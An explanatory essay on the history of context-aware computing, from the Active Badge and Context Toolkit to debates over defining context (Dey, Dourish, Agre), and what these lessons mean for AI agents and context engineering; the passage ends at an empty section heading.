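# What two decades of context-aware computing learned about defining and sensing context, and which lessons hold for AI agents

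## What is context-aware computing, and how does such a system work?

Context-aware computing is a field of computer science that builds systems which use information about the situation around them to choose what to show or do. This information, called context, may be where a person is, who else is in the room, the time of day or the noise level, though researchers have never quite agreed on what counts as context. *A Survey of Context-Aware Mobile Computing Research* (Chen and Kotz, 2000) lists what the field had built in its first decade: tourist guides that show information about the place where the visitor is standing, reminders that go off when someone arrives at a chosen place, and a mobile phone that rings, vibrates or stays silent depending on whether it is in a hand, on a table or in a suitcase.

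The field grew out of ubiquitous computing, a research programme at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) that aimed to spread computers through everyday objects and places until people stopped noticing them. Mark Weiser, who coined the name in 1988, presented the idea to a general audience in *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991), where he compared computers with electric motors. Around 1900, a factory ran dozens or hundreds of machines off a single engine. By 1991, a typical car had 22 motors that its driver had no reason to think about. Weiser's group built computers in three sizes, roughly those of a Post-it note, a sheet of paper and a blackboard, and wanted hundreds of them in a room.

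Such machines would need some record of where they were. Weiser expected that a computer could use the identity of its room alone to adapt its behaviour usefully "without requiring even a hint of artificial intelligence". An appointment diary, for example, could fill itself in by guessing what people were doing from data about rooms and files. Several people spending time in one room would count as a meeting, and its subject would most probably be whatever files they had open on the room's display.

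By then, engineers at Olivetti Research Ltd in Cambridge, England, had developed a sensor for this, the Active Badge, a tag that reports its wearer's whereabouts to a network of receivers. They first installed it in February 1990. *The Active Badge Location System* (Want, Hopper and colleagues, 1992) reported that the system had over 100 badges and 200 sensors at four sites in the city. *The Active Badge System*, from the laboratory's successor, AT&T Laboratories Cambridge, later reported more than 1,500 badges and 2,000 sensors across European universities.

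Schilit and Theimer (1994), in *Disseminating active map information to mobile hosts*, described a server that supplies programs with the positions of people and things and with changes in them. Dey and Abowd, in *Towards a Better Understanding of Context and Context-Awareness*, credit that article with the first use of "context-aware", for software that adapts to where it is used, to the people and objects nearby, and to changes in those objects over time.

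### One phone call, stage by stage

The Active Badge was first used to help a receptionist put telephone calls through to people who were away from their desks. A sample of the receptionist's screen in the 1992 paper lists Roy Want, one of the badge's designers, with a 77% likelihood of being in the meeting room, at extension 309.

**Sensor reading.** His badge is about 55 millimetres square, weighs 40 grams and clips to a shirt. Every 15 seconds it sends out a unique code in infrared light for a tenth of a second. Infrared reflects off partitions but does not pass through walls, so a sensor that picks up the code effectively identifies the room the badge is in. The long gaps between signals let the batteries last about a year and leave time for other badges to transmit. Two signals in the same room collide only if one begins within a tenth of a second before or after the other, which is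 a window of 0.2 seconds in every 15, or a chance of 2 in 150. The designers chose timing components with a loose 10% tolerance so that two badges that collided would drift out of step within a few signals rather than keep colliding. Each sensor can hold 20 sightings until a central computer collects them.

The central computer collects a badge code and a sensor's address, which it must interpret before they are useful to a receptionist. *Personal Interactive Computing Objects*, by Want and Hopper, describes one look-up that turns the code into a name and another that turns the sensor's address into a place. A further look-up gives the nearest telephone extension. The name is correct only if people wear their own badges. As Want and colleagues put it, the system tracks "badges and NOT people", and anyone who would rather not be found can leave their badge on a desk.

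**Stored state.** The software adds the time to each sighting and stores the badge, location and time in a list covering the last five minutes. It uses this list to work out what to display. A likelihood below 100% means that the person is moving around. After five minutes without a sighting, the screen shows the last place and time; after 24 hours it shows only the day, and after a week the word "AWAY". On the sample screen, which shows noon, T. King also appears in the meeting room, but with "11:20" instead of a percentage. King was seen there forty minutes ago and may have left since. The designers kept all of this out of permanent storage to calm fears of long-term monitoring.

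**Rule.** In the original system, the receptionist applied the rule herself. She could send the call to the extension on the screen or, for someone like King, ring the last known room and ask whoever picked up. Staff soon wanted more specific rules than "ring the nearest phone". Most people would prefer not to take an unexpected call when their boss has just called them in, some did not want calls over lunch, and a group in an unscheduled meeting might want no calls at all. Besides location, Want and Hopper mention that such rules need the time, whose office the person is in, who else is there and who is calling. For example, a rule for Roy Want might be to hold all calls except those from home when he is in the meeting room with two or more other people.

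**Action.** The best-known early context-aware system relied, for most of its working life, on a receptionist to read a screen and transfer calls by hand. The laboratory built an interface that let some switchboards route calls automatically, but it stayed a proof of concept because the switchboards were proprietary, British rules on connecting equipment to the telephone network were strict, and no UK company would do the software work.

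The system seems to have worked well in that form. In the first ten working days, substantially fewer calls failed to reach the right person, and after a month the receptionist found it hard to manage on the rare occasions it was down. However, Want and colleagues were reporting on their own 32-person laboratory and give no call counts.

### Who starts it, and what comes out

*Context-Aware Computing Applications* (Schilit, Adams and Want, 1994) gave the field its first classification. It drew on work with the PARCTAB, a palm-sized computer from PARC that sent out its own identifying signal in each room. The paper sorts programs by whether the task is to get information or carry out a command, and by whether a person or the system starts it. One of these two distinctions separates the receptionist's screen from the automatic switchboard.

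| | A person starts it | The system starts it |
|---|---|---|
| **Information** | A list of printers puts the nearest ones first | A shared drawing program switches to the whiteboard of whichever room the user enters |
| **Command** | "Print" sends the document to the nearest printer | A rooster crows when someone makes coffee |

The rooster example shows a complete rule at work. Someone had attached an Active Badge to the coffee maker in the kitchen. A program called Watchdog read a file of rules, each of which specified a badge, a location, a type of event and a command to run. The coffee rule contained the coffee maker's badge, the kitchen, the event "arriving" and a command to play a sound file. A rule could run any command that the computer's operating system accepted, so another rule could open a window on the nearest screen when a user double-clicked the button on a badge.

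Schilit and colleagues pointed out that automatic rules are hard to time. A person walking down a corridor passes through several states in a minute, and a system that fires a rule at each one is a nuisance, while one that waits to see where the person ends up feels sluggish. They also named the accuracy and timeliness of the underlying information as an unsolved problem.

They also held that the original badge system "did not take context into account", which is odd because Roy Want co-wrote both papers. Dey and Abowd report that the badge was commonly considered the first research on context-aware computing. The two views rest on different definitions. A screen of locations doesn't qualify if a program has to change its own behaviour, but it does under Dey and Abowd's broader definition, which only requires showing someone relevant context.

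Applications used location more than any other kind of context, whichever way one counts. Chen and Kotz found few applications that used anything else, none that they considered especially compelling, and none that had become widely available to everyday users.

### The Context Toolkit

Progress was slow partly because developers tended to write new sensor-reading code for each of these programs. In *The Context Toolkit*, Salber, Dey and Abowd (1999) borrowed a remedy from graphical interfaces. When a programmer puts a menu on a screen, a ready-made component called a widget handles the mouse input and passes the user's choice to the program, which doesn't have to change if the user switches to a pen. Their toolkit, built mostly at the Georgia Institute of Technology, offered the same convenience for sensors.

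A context widget is a software component that handles one kind of sensing. The IdentityPresence widget, for example, monitors a single location and stores the location, the last person detected there, and when that person arrived. A program can request these values or subscribe to be notified whenever someone arrives or leaves. The readings could come from Active Badges, a camera, voice recognition or login records without any change to the program using them.

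Interpreters turn one piece of context into another at a higher level. Some simply convert data, such as a badge code to a name or coordinates to a street. Others infer, for example, that a meeting is probably taking place when several people are in a room and the sound level is high. Aggregators gather all the context about one person, place or thing, so a program can query one component instead of every sensor in the building. *A Conceptual Framework and a Toolkit for Supporting the Rapid Prototyping* (Dey, Abowd and Salber, 2001) adds services, which carry out actions such as switching on a light, and discoverers, which keep a register of running components and how to reach them.

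They then rebuilt the receptionist's program on paper from these parts. Each infrared sensor gets a widget. When the sensor in the meeting room picks up a code, its widget calls an interpreter that returns "Roy Want". The widget then stores the sighting and passes it to Roy Want's aggregator, which collects his sightings from all over the building. The receptionist's program subscribes to the aggregators of all the staff and uses a second interpreter to turn rooms into extensions. The call goes through the same stages as before, but a second program, such as an electronic board showing who is in the building, can now use the same widgets and aggregators without dealing with the sensors directly.

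Engineers liked this because they could replace the badges with floor sensors without changing any of the programs. Several programs could also share one source of readings, which kept running and kept its history even when no one was using it. Dey and colleagues hoped it would improve design too, since developers who start from whatever sensor is at hand tend to imagine only the uses that sensor suggests.

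Salber and colleagues report how little code it took to add context to an existing program. An electronic whiteboard at Georgia Tech started recording informal meetings when somebody wrote on it or erased something. A member of their research group changed it to start when two or more people gathered around it, which took 25 lines of code in a program of 892. The toolkit underneath ran to about 12,400 lines, but it only has to be written once. This is one program, and the programmer came from the researchers' own group. The line count also measures only how easily a developer can get context into a program, not whether the program is right to treat two people standing at a whiteboard as a meeting.

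This separation had a drawback that was visible from the start. Critics of graphical widgets had complained that they hide how input comes in. Dey and colleagues replied that a program can query a context widget for its sensor's type, resolution and accuracy, but the widget leaves these details out by default. The IdentityPresence widget, for example, has no field for a figure like Roy Want's 77%.

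### Terms for AI agents

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, which are pieces of software such as a web search, a file editor or a payment system. The model calls a tool by writing a request, and the result comes back as text. The context window is the text that the model can take into account at one time, including the task, tool results and the model's own earlier output. It usually starts with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever deploys the model. "Context" here means text, whereas in "context-aware" it means the situation in which people use a system. A long context window therefore doesn't guarantee that the model has a correct picture of that situation.

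An agent that can send emails and delete files needs to know whom it works for, what it may do and whether its actions have real effects. It has to infer this from the text it receives, much as the badge system had to infer Roy Want's location from an infrared signal. The builders of context-aware systems spent two decades finding out how such inferences go wrong. Each of their results is worth checking against agents, because a language model can use a reading in ways that a four-field rule could not.

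## What counts as context?

The rule for holding Roy Want's calls uses where he is, who is with him and who is calling, but not the temperature of the room or the rain outside. Whoever writes such a rule has to decide which facts matter, and researchers wanted a definition of context that would help with that decision.

### Lists and synonyms

Most early definitions of context began with a list. Schilit and colleagues named "where you are, who you are with, and what resources are nearby" as the important aspects, then added lighting, noise, the cost of a network connection and whether the user is with a manager or a co-worker. Dey and Abowd's survey collected other lists from the 1990s, which include the season, the temperature, and the user's emotional state and focus of attention.

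A list gives no guidance on anything that isn't on it. Dey and colleagues used a person's interests as a test case. A handheld guide that recommends conference talks needs to know which topics its owner likes, but the earlier lists don't mention interests or offer a way to tell whether they count as context. Chen and Kotz found that the time of day didn't fit the three headings they took from Schilit's work (computing, user and physical context), so they added a fourth.

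Other researchers defined context with a synonym, such as "environment", "situation", "surroundings" or "setting". These words are too broad to help a designer decide what to leave out. The researchers also disagreed about whether they meant the person's environment or the program's. A phone in a coat pocket has dark, quiet surroundings while its owner sits at a noisy dinner in the next room.

### Dey and Abowd's definition

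Dey and Abowd replaced the list with a test for whether information counts as context. They define context as "any information that can be used to characterize the situation of an ...". Entities are the people, places and objects "considered relevant" to the interaction between a user and a program, including the user and the program themselves. To apply the test, a designer names the entities involved in a task and asks whether each piece of information characterises the situation of one of them.

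Their example is a person using a spreadsheet to add up a list of weights. The entities are the user and the spreadsheet. The user's location is context, because the program should show the total in pounds and ounces in the United States and in kilograms in Canada. Other people in the room are not context, because they don't affect the user or the program in this task.

Read literally, though, the definition counts the other people's presence as context, because whether someone is alone or in company is plainly a fact about their situation. Dey and Abowd exclude it by appealing to the task, which their definition of context doesn't mention. The task appears only in their companion definition of a context-aware system, which uses context to provide relevant information or services, "where relevancy depends on the user's task".

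A small change to the task also changes what counts as context. If the weights belong to patients at a clinic, a stranger standing behind the user matters a good deal. Dey's *Understanding and Using Context* (2001) kept the definition but switched the example to an indoor tour guide. The weather is not context in that example, but the presence of other people is, because the sites a visitor's companions go to may also interest the visitor. Dey and Abowd had already counted the forecast as context for an outdoor guide that schedules a tour.

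The definition also does not depend on how the computer got the information. A user's identity is context whether a camera recognises their face or they type their name at a login screen. Lieberman and Selker's *Out of Context* (2000) instead defines context as everything that affects a computation except the explicit input and output. Under that definition, the recognised face is context but the typed name is input.

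They accepted that the answer then depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. In the badge system as a whole, Roy Want's location counts as context because nobody types it in. But a badge code is ordinary input to the small component that receives it and returns a name.

Dey and colleagues avoided this difficulty by counting both kinds of information as context. They called their definition "quite general" and accepted that it makes almost any program context-aware to the extent that it reacts to input.

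Designers also need to know where to look for information to test, so Dey and Abowd singled out four kinds as primary context: identity, location, time and activity. Each works as an index to other information. Given a person's identity, for example, a program can look up a phone number, an email address, a birthday or a list of friends. These are secondary context, attributes of an entity that a program can find using primary context. The receptionist's screen used a room in this way to find a telephone extension. Some look-ups need two pieces of primary context, such as a place and a date for a weather forecast.

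The scheme suits facts that someone has already put in a directory. Activity fits it least well, because a program usually has to infer what a person is doing, while a badge can supply identity and location and a clock can supply the time. By 2001 Dey and colleagues had widened "activity" to "status", which covers nearly anything that isn't a name, a place or a time, including a room's temperature, a person's tiredness, a group's enthusiasm and the load on a processor.

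### Relevant according to whom?

Users find it tedious to tell a program about their circumstances, and most wouldn't know which details it could use. Dey and Abowd would therefore have the system collect context automatically, an approach that "puts the decisions about what is relevant into the designer's hands". They argue that the designer should have spent far more time than the user analysing the situations in which people will run the program.

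One example is an electronic tour guide that displays information about a site when a visitor walks up to it. The program detects only that the visitor is nearby. Its designer decided in advance to treat being near a site as being interested in it, so a visitor who stops there to tie a shoelace gets the same information.

This is a reasonable way to build software, but it means the definition does little to determine what counts as context. Two designers can apply it to the same task, produce different lists, and have no way to settle who is right. Dey conceded in 2001 that designers "will obviously not think of everything" that individual users need. He hoped users might one day adapt programs themselves by describing the situations in which they wanted a response.

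Chen and Kotz pay more attention to what a program does with the information. They call context active if it changes the program's behaviour, and passive if the program only displays it or stores it for later. A person's location is active context when a switchboard uses it to forward their calls automatically, but the same location is passive on PARC's Active Map, which showed people's faces at their current positions.

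The computer scientist Terry Winograd went further in 2001, in the same journal issue as Dey and colleagues' article. Lueg's *Context-Aware Artefacts* quotes his central claim that "features of the world become context through their use". On this account, something becomes context when someone relies on it to interpret something else, not because of its own properties. For example, the sound level in a meeting room becomes context only when someone takes it as a sign that a meeting is under way.

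Dey and Abowd ask whether information *can* be used, while Winograd asks whether it *is* used. A designer can list what could be used before anyone switches the system on, but what people do use only becomes clear as they act. Winograd's version explains why the weather is context for one tour guide and not for another, but it is much less help to an engineer who has to choose the sensors in advance. Saul Greenberg and Paul Dourish raised related objections, arguing that context takes shape in the course of an activity.

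### More than location

In practice, context-aware systems usually sensed location. Schmidt, Beigl and Gellersen argued in *There is more to Context than Location* that location often stood in for something more complex that the system couldn't sense. Their example is a person on an internet phone call who starts alone in the office, is interrupted by a colleague, walks to the car park and drives away. Ideally the phone would adjust its volume and loudspeaker along the way. A location sensor can distinguish the office from the car park, but it can't detect the interruption, because the caller hasn't moved.

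In their model, each context has a name, a set of relevant features and a range of values for each feature. They sort the features under six headings, three for the people involved and three for the physical environment, and treat changes over time as further context.

| Human factors | Physical environment |
|---|---|
| **User:** habits, emotional state, bodily condition | **Location:** absolute position, position relative to other things |
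| **Social environment:** who is nearby, how the group interacts | **Infrastructure:** resources for computing and communication |
| **Tasks:** current activity, general goals | **Physical conditions:** noise, light, pressure |

Schmidt and colleagues also built two prototypes to show that cheap sensors could supply some of this. They put a light sensor in a Palm Pilot, a handheld computer, to control the screen's backlight. They fitted another handheld, the Newton MessagePad, with two mercury switches so that the display rotated with the device. Users could already rotate the Newton's display through its software, but they hardly ever did. Both features are now common on phones, and neither depends on the user's location.

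Both work because the device has to interpret very little before it acts on a reading. A dark room calls for a brighter screen almost regardless of what the user is doing. Schmidt and colleagues found that other work beyond location tended to produce either simple readings, such as noise and temperature, or measures carefully crafted for one application, such as a user's level of attention. They offered no method for choosing features either, and called finding a sufficient set "the general challenge".

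Researchers did come to agree on the broad categories of context. Bauer and Novotny (2017), in *A consolidated view of context for intelligent systems*, compared 36 models of context from several fields and found five categories common to the models, including social context, location and time. A designer who accepts all five still has to decide which facts in each category a particular program needs.

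### What the systems actually sensed

In 2003, Lueg compared the definitions of context in published papers on context-aware systems with the aspects of context that the researchers went on to handle. He repeatedly found what he called a reduction step, from a broad definition to a few aspects. Dey and colleagues start from "any information", then add in the next sentence that context is typically the location, identity and state of people, groups and objects. Gross and Prinz, who wanted to keep members of a working group aware of one another's activities, started from the conditions in which something exists or occurs, but ended up with people, places and artefacts.

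According to Lueg, the aspects that remain after this step are ones that developers selected in advance and that the technology of the day could handle, because either a sensor could measure them or users would supply them.

This is slightly unfair to Dey and colleagues, since "typically" allows for other things. But they too complained that designers start from the available sensors, and they limited their own work to context that sensors could detect automatically. *An operational definition of context* (2007) still found many definitions "driven by the ease of implementation". Lueg discusses only a handful of projects and gives no count, so his check shows that well-known researchers had this habit, but not how common it was.

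Lueg accepts that all software leaves things out, but he objects to fixing in advance what will be relevant. His best evidence comes from Robertson, who attended weekly meetings at a software company for seven months and recorded them on video and audio. The business situation kept changing, but nothing that sensors could measure changed recognisably, so a badge system would presumably have logged much the same data every week.

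Lueg connects this to the frame problem in artificial intelligence, which is roughly the problem of deciding which aspects of the world a program's model must include and how to keep the model up to date as the world changes. He imagines transmitters at the doors of a theatre that switch every phone to a quiet setting. That works until the theatre hosts a reception, where nobody minds a ringing phone. A developer can add receptions to the model, but then has to think of the next exception. Lueg prefers systems that people can easily adapt to their own circumstances, because a system that recognises context for them also takes over responsibility that used to be theirs.

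### A formula for AI agents

In *Context Engineering 2.0*, Hua, Ye and colleagues (2025) applied Dey's definition to language-model agents. Context engineering means deciding how a system collects, stores, manages and uses contextual information so that a machine understands the task and performs it better. The name is recent, but Hua and colleagues argue the practice is more than twenty years old and count the Context Toolkit as an early example.

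They also object that people now use "context" too narrowly, for little more than chat history and system prompts. An agent's context window holds what linguists call "cotext", the text surrounding a word or phrase, as distinct from situational context, the relevant surroundings that are not text (Bradley and Dunlop, 2005, *Towards a Multidisciplinary Model of Context to Support Context-Aware Computing*).

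Hua and colleagues turn Dey's definition into set notation. For any entity e, Char(e) is the set of information that characterises e. E_rel is the set of entities relevant to a given interaction. The context C of that interaction is then:

C = ⋃ Char(e), taken over every e in E_rel

The symbol ⋃ stands for union. It means gathering all the information about all the relevant entities into one set, with duplicates counted once.

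Their example is Gemini CLI, a coding agent from Google that developers run by typing commands in a terminal. A user asks it to search for related documentation, and the relevant entities can include these six:

| Entity e | Examples of what Char(e) contains |
|---|---|
| User | The request |
| Gemini CLI | System instructions, configuration |
| Terminal environment | The folder in which the user is working |
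| External tools | Available plugins and search tools |
| Memory | The history of the session, stored knowledge |
| Model service | What the model can do, the format of its responses |

C combines everything in the right-hand column. The formula takes E_rel as given, so it has no rule for choosing the entities in the left-hand column. Hua and colleagues define E_rel, using Dey's phrase, as the entities "considered relevant to the interaction", but they don't specify who considers them relevant.

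Suppose a developer asks such an agent to delete some old test data, and the database also holds live customer records. If E_rel omits the database, C omits that fact too and is still a valid set. Adding the database to E_rel may not be enough. In principle Char(database) holds everything that characterises the database, but a working program fetches only some of this, perhaps the name, the size and a list of tables. Somebody therefore has to choose which entities to include and then which facts to fetch about each.

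Another problem is that a union doesn't record where a fact came from unless the fact carries a label. Without labels, C treats an instruction from the user the same as a sentence from a downloaded file. Hua and colleagues describe systems that tag information with its source, but the formula doesn't require these tags.

The task comes in only later. In their notation, context engineering takes C and a task and produces a function that processes C. The function's operations may include selecting the most relevant elements, although C was supposed to contain only information about relevant entities. Presumably, a rough selection comes first and a finer one follows.

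Hua and colleagues list several rules of thumb for the finer selection. A system can favour information that is close in meaning to the request, came from earlier steps of the task, is recent or often used, or suits the user's known preferences. It can also drop duplicates. These rules are reasonable, but a year-old note about the customer records would score badly on recency and frequency if nobody had opened it since. It might also score badly on similarity if its author wrote about "billing" and never mentioned test data. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that selection methods still miss useful signals and let noise through. A system can't include everything either, because AI coding performance often drops once the context window is more than about half full, according to a 2025 observation they cite.

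Google's engineers decided which information Gemini CLI loads when it starts. Developers can add to this by writing files named GEMINI.md, which describe a project's background, tools and coding conventions. Dey had hoped that users would adapt systems to their own needs, and these files go some way towards that.

The agent can then add to its context as it works. After a command fails, it may open a configuration file that nobody listed as relevant, and the file becomes context in Winograd's sense because the agent uses it. But the agent needs some cue to look for more information. In the database example, the deletion would run without an error, so the agent would have no reason to open the note.

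## Can context be specified before the activity begins?

A developer who writes a GEMINI.md file before the agent starts work has to decide in advance which facts will matter. Whoever wrote Watchdog's coffee rule had to do the same, choosing the badge, the place and the event before anyone made coffee. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context* (2004), Paul Dourish, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, argued that context cannot in general be specified in advance, because people settle what counts as context as they act.

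Dourish examined other researchers' definitions of context, including Dey and colleagues' "any information", rather than offering a better one. He found that they shared four assumptions, which together make up the representational view, in which context is something to encode. He contrasted this with an interactional view, in which context is something people do.

| The representational view: context is... | The interactional reply |
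|---|---|
| **Information**, which software can encode like any other | Relevance is a relation. A fact matters, or doesn't, to a particular activity |
| **Delineable**: a designer can list in advance what counts for an application | People widen and narrow what counts as they go along |
| **Stable**: the list may differ between applications, but not between one occasion and the next | What counts is particular to each occasion and to the people taking part |
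| **Separable** from the activity, which happens inside it | People produce and maintain context through the activity itself |

The rule that holds Roy Want's calls when he is in the meeting room with two or more other people makes all four assumptions. Whoever wrote the rule treats the number of people as information, chooses it beforehand, applies it to every meeting and regards it as part of the meeting's surroundings. But three people may be in the room to eat sandwiches rather than to meet. Or they may be arguing about whether three is enough to take a vote, in which case the number of people is the subject of the meeting rather than part of its surroundings.

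Dourish considered the assumption of separability the most important, and he challenges it with his main example. Two people are talking about a book they have both read. The book's author is central to the conversation, while the scorer of the winning goal in the 1953 FA Cup Final is irrelevant. Most people would use "context" for things between these extremes, such as the pair's earlier conversations or the author's coming visit to a local bookshop. Then one of them remarks that the place is rather public and suggests moving. The remark turns their location from context into content, although a location sensor would give the same reading before and after it.

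This is good evidence that relevance shifts during an activity, but weaker evidence against listing types of context in advance, since everybody's list already included location.

### Two readings of Suchman

Researchers on both sides of this argument cited the same anthropologist, Lucy Suchman. According to Dourish, Weiser named her work among the studies that inspired ubiquitous computing, and Abowd, Dey's co-author, later cited her as a reason to build systems that don't expect users to follow a script. Dourish thought they had taken her criticism of modelling as a request for better models.

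Suchman was a doctoral student at PARC when Xerox launched a large photocopier. Xerox advertised that customers only had to press the green button, but customers complained that the machine was too complicated. In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007), Suchman recalls that she persuaded her colleagues to install one at PARC and filmed co-workers trying to use it. These scientists and engineers also had trouble. She concluded that they struggled because this particular machine was unfamiliar, and that however good the instructions were, people would still have to work out what they meant.

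Meanwhile, her colleagues were designing an "intelligent" help system for the copier, based on how AI researchers then understood action. In their view, a person first has a plan, and the plan prescribes what they do "at whatever level of detail one might imagine", as Suchman put it in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985). If so, a machine could follow its user by recognising the plan. But the copier could register only actions that changed its own state, so it could not detect a user frowning at the wrong tray or asking a friend for help.

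Suchman reversed the order, saying that plans derive from situated action, her term for how people act in response to the circumstances in front of them. She argued that a plan is more like a map than a model of the action. A mapmaker can leave out most of the detail because the traveller can see the ground. Similarly, the instruction to "load the upper tray" works for someone who can look at the machine and find a tray.

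She still treats plans as one of several resources for deciding what to do next, as Dourish stressed in *Seeking a Foundation for Context-Aware Computing* (2001). A list of contextual features could presumably serve the same purpose, provided that somebody can compare it with the situation. The badge system couldn't make that comparison, because its only information about the meeting room came from the sensor that had produced the reading.

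### How people make a background

Suchman and Dourish both drew on ethnomethodology, Harold Garfinkel's sociological study of how people make their actions orderly and understandable to one another. Many sociologists explain this order by rules that people absorb from their society. Ethnomethodologists reply that a rule is real only to the extent that people follow it, point to it and hold each other to it.

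Suchman describes an experiment by Garfinkel that shows how much of this work people do without noticing. Students asked a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems, and the counsellor gave random answers. The students still heard advice in them. When one answer contradicted another, they decided that the counsellor had learned more and changed his mind, or they reinterpreted his earlier answers. The students supplied the context that made the answers meaningful, but the experiment also shows that people can confidently build a context around random answers.

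Dourish relied most on the sociologist Harvey Sacks, who founded the study of naturally occurring conversation. Sacks had asked how people make things ordinary. When someone says, "I saw an accident on my way to the bank this morning," the listener hears the accident as news and doesn't ask why the speaker goes to banks, why people run errands in the morning or how one comes to see an accident. The speaker presents these things as ordinary by not explaining them, and the listener accepts this. If every such assumption needed an explanation, conversation would be impossible. What is ordinary also depends on the group. An astronaut, for example, can mention in passing that Africa has just gone by overhead.

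Dourish thinks context works in the same way. People turn something into background by treating it as background, and others have to recognise that they are doing so. The analogy is limited, however, because the speaker only made the trip to the bank unremarkable. The trip was already under way before anybody mentioned it, and a phone could have recorded it.

In *Context*, Whitehead (2024) uses a recorded phone call to argue against what conversation analysts call the "bucket" theory, in which context is a container that exists before the action and determines it. In 2008, a caller named Joe complained on a South African radio show that the ANC government had made "a helluva mess". He invited the host to agree, and the host paused for 0.4 seconds. Joe insisted, and the host paused for 0.8 seconds. Joe then said that he was Black, not white. Whitehead reads this as a response to the silence,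 meant to rule out the racial motive that a white caller's complaint might have suggested.

Joe's race was a fact throughout the call, but it became context when he used it to deal with a disagreement that seemed to be coming. A system that stored every caller's race would have had this fact from the start, but it would still have needed to interpret a pause of less than a second to tell when the fact mattered. Whitehead adds that the list of facts that might matter has no natural end, since it can include earlier conversations, relationships, politics and history.

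Saul Greenberg reached a similar conclusion from the designer's perspective. Salvador and Anderson quote his description of context as "a dynamic construct" that one has to view over time and across episodes of use. Two situations can look alike but differ in ways that no designer could list. For example, the same three people might meet in the same room on two Tuesdays, once to review a budget and once to tell one of them that he is losing his job. A call from his wife would interrupt the first meeting, but he might badly want to take it during the second.

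Salvador and Anderson similarly object that Dey's definition covers the variables but not their values. A designer may know that the social situation matters but have no way to tell which social situation the system is in. Longer lists of variables make this problem worse. Kirsh (2001) argues in *The Context of Work* that the context of office work includes the state of the task, people's concepts, their social relations and the local work culture. Someone would have to supply a value for each of these at every meeting.

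### A weak claim and a strong one

Dourish's argument contains two claims that are easy to confuse. The weaker is that nobody can fix in advance which facts will be relevant to an activity, and the stronger is that software cannot represent context at all. He comes close to the stronger claim when he accuses researchers of a "category error", and when he suggests that the meaning of a technology may "never be removed from the social world and encoded in the technical".

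The conversations support the weak claim well. Neither Joe nor the host could have specified before the call that Joe's race would matter, and his race might never have come up if the host had agreed with him.

They do not support the strong claim, and Whitehead's own analysis counts against it. That analysis is a written description of the context of a phone call, keyed to numbered lines of a transcript, and anyone could store it in a database. Producing it took a trained analyst who knew something about South African politics and wrote it after the call. These are serious obstacles for a program that has to act during the call, but they concern timing and knowledge, whereas the strong claim is that the task is impossible in principle.

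A defender of the strong claim could answer that Whitehead recorded an account of the context, not the context itself, which Joe and the host maintained between them. That is true, but an account can still be useful, as a weather map is to someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. If "context" means a shared understanding that people maintain by interacting, then by definition no sensor reading is context. An engineer who uses Dey's definition can accept this and still collect information that helps determine whether a phone should ring.

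### The engineers' reply

Engineers can also point out that much of life is stable enough to describe in advance. In *Changing Places* (2001), Agre attributes this stability to institutions, which he defines as persistent structures of roles and rules, such as the theatre, marriage or the stock market. He observes that people have traditionally constructed buildings to fit them. A theatre has separate places for dressing, performing, watching and buying tickets, so a device that detects which one it is in can infer a lot. Similarly, Dey and colleagues' conference assistant can work out which talk a visitor is attending because the organisers publish a timetable of rooms and times.

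Mobile devices weaken this link between places and activities. A mobile phone can connect someone in a theatre seat to an employer, a reporter or the dentist's office, each with its own rules about what matters. Agre expected places to become a poorer guide to activities as such devices spread, which was a problem for context-aware computing because it was meant to serve those devices.

The other reply is that software has to represent something. Chalmers points out in *A Historical View of Context* (2004) that any program has finite storage and a fixed set of data structures, so a designer's choice is "not whether to reduce, objectify or constrain users' context, but how". He thought Dourish's principle that users, not designers, create meaning was too narrow, because designers influence meaning whether they want to or not. Dourish had already granted in 2001 that the designer has influence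 but not absolute control, so their views are closer than Chalmers suggests.

Chalmers also doubts that the two views are as incompatible as Dourish believed. Dourish traced them to rival traditions in social science, one that looks for objective models of society and one that treats social facts as continually produced by interpretation. Chalmers answers that people both act without thinking about it and step back to make categories and write procedures. He quotes Bardram, who designed computer systems for hospitals and found that although work is improvised, formal plans give order to almost every organisation.

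### Reorganising the activity

There is a more drastic way to make context specifiable in advance, which is to change what people do until it matches the specification. Agre calls this the capture model and regards it as the main tradition of computer system design. He divides it into five stages, several of which he illustrates with a library:

1. **Analysis.** An analyst reduces the activity to basic elements. A library has books and patrons, and a patron can check a book out or return it.
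2. **Articulation.** The analyst writes a grammar, a set of formal rules that generates every permitted sequence of actions. For example, a return has to follow a loan.
3. **Imposition.** The institution gets people to act in those sequences. The library puts a theft detector and a guard by the door, so that nobody leaves with a book they haven't checked out.
4. **Instrumentation.** Bar codes and scanners record each step.
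5. **Elaboration.** The institution finds further uses for the accumulated records, such as marketing, surveillance or quality control.

A book is on loan because somebody scanned it, so the librarian's computer does not have to infer the loan from the book's position or the reader's behaviour. The four assumptions of the representational view are close to true within the library because the library has designed its doors and its procedures for staff and readers to make them so.

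A system that imposes structure on an activity makes extra work for people, who have to fill in forms, swipe cards and describe what they do in a controlled vocabulary. They may refuse, use the system only superficially, or fight over who gets to see the records. More structure lets the system do more, but it also requires more effort from users. Agre mentions systems that record the reasoning behind a design. If designers have to split their reasons into very small units, the records are easier to search, but entering them slows down the design work.

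Meetings are much harder to capture than loans. A device that supports a meeting has to distinguish participants from people who happen to be nearby, detect whether the meeting has started or people are still making small talk, and identify which agenda item they are discussing, even when somebody jumps ahead. These facts exist only in how the people in the room treat one another. The chair could press a button at the start of each item, but without that input the system has to infer which item is under discussion.

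Agre concludes that designers have three "unpalatable" options. They can stick to physical quantities such as temperature and to activities that people already do through a computer. They can impose a detailed grammar on everyone involved. Or they can use proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the facts of interest. He finds proxies especially common in the literature on context-aware systems and considers them reasonable where mistakes do little harm.

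One such system, by Sawhney and colleagues, displayed information to people walking past. It used a camera to track their heads and counted a glance at the screen as interest in the current topic. A wrong guess did almost no harm. But once passers-by realised that their head movements affected the display, they wanted cues that would help them control it. The designers had treated a glance as context, and people had started to use it as a command. This is a small example of what Dourish described, since the same movement changed from background into action while looking the same on camera. However, the evidence comes from the designers' informal observations. Agre's claim that tools for meetings would "fail annoyingly" if they had to guess when a meeting had begun was also only a forecast.

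On Agre's account, whether a designer can specify context beforehand depends partly on how far people will let an institution standardise their behaviour. People accept far more standardisation in a library than they would at dinner with friends.

### A middle ground

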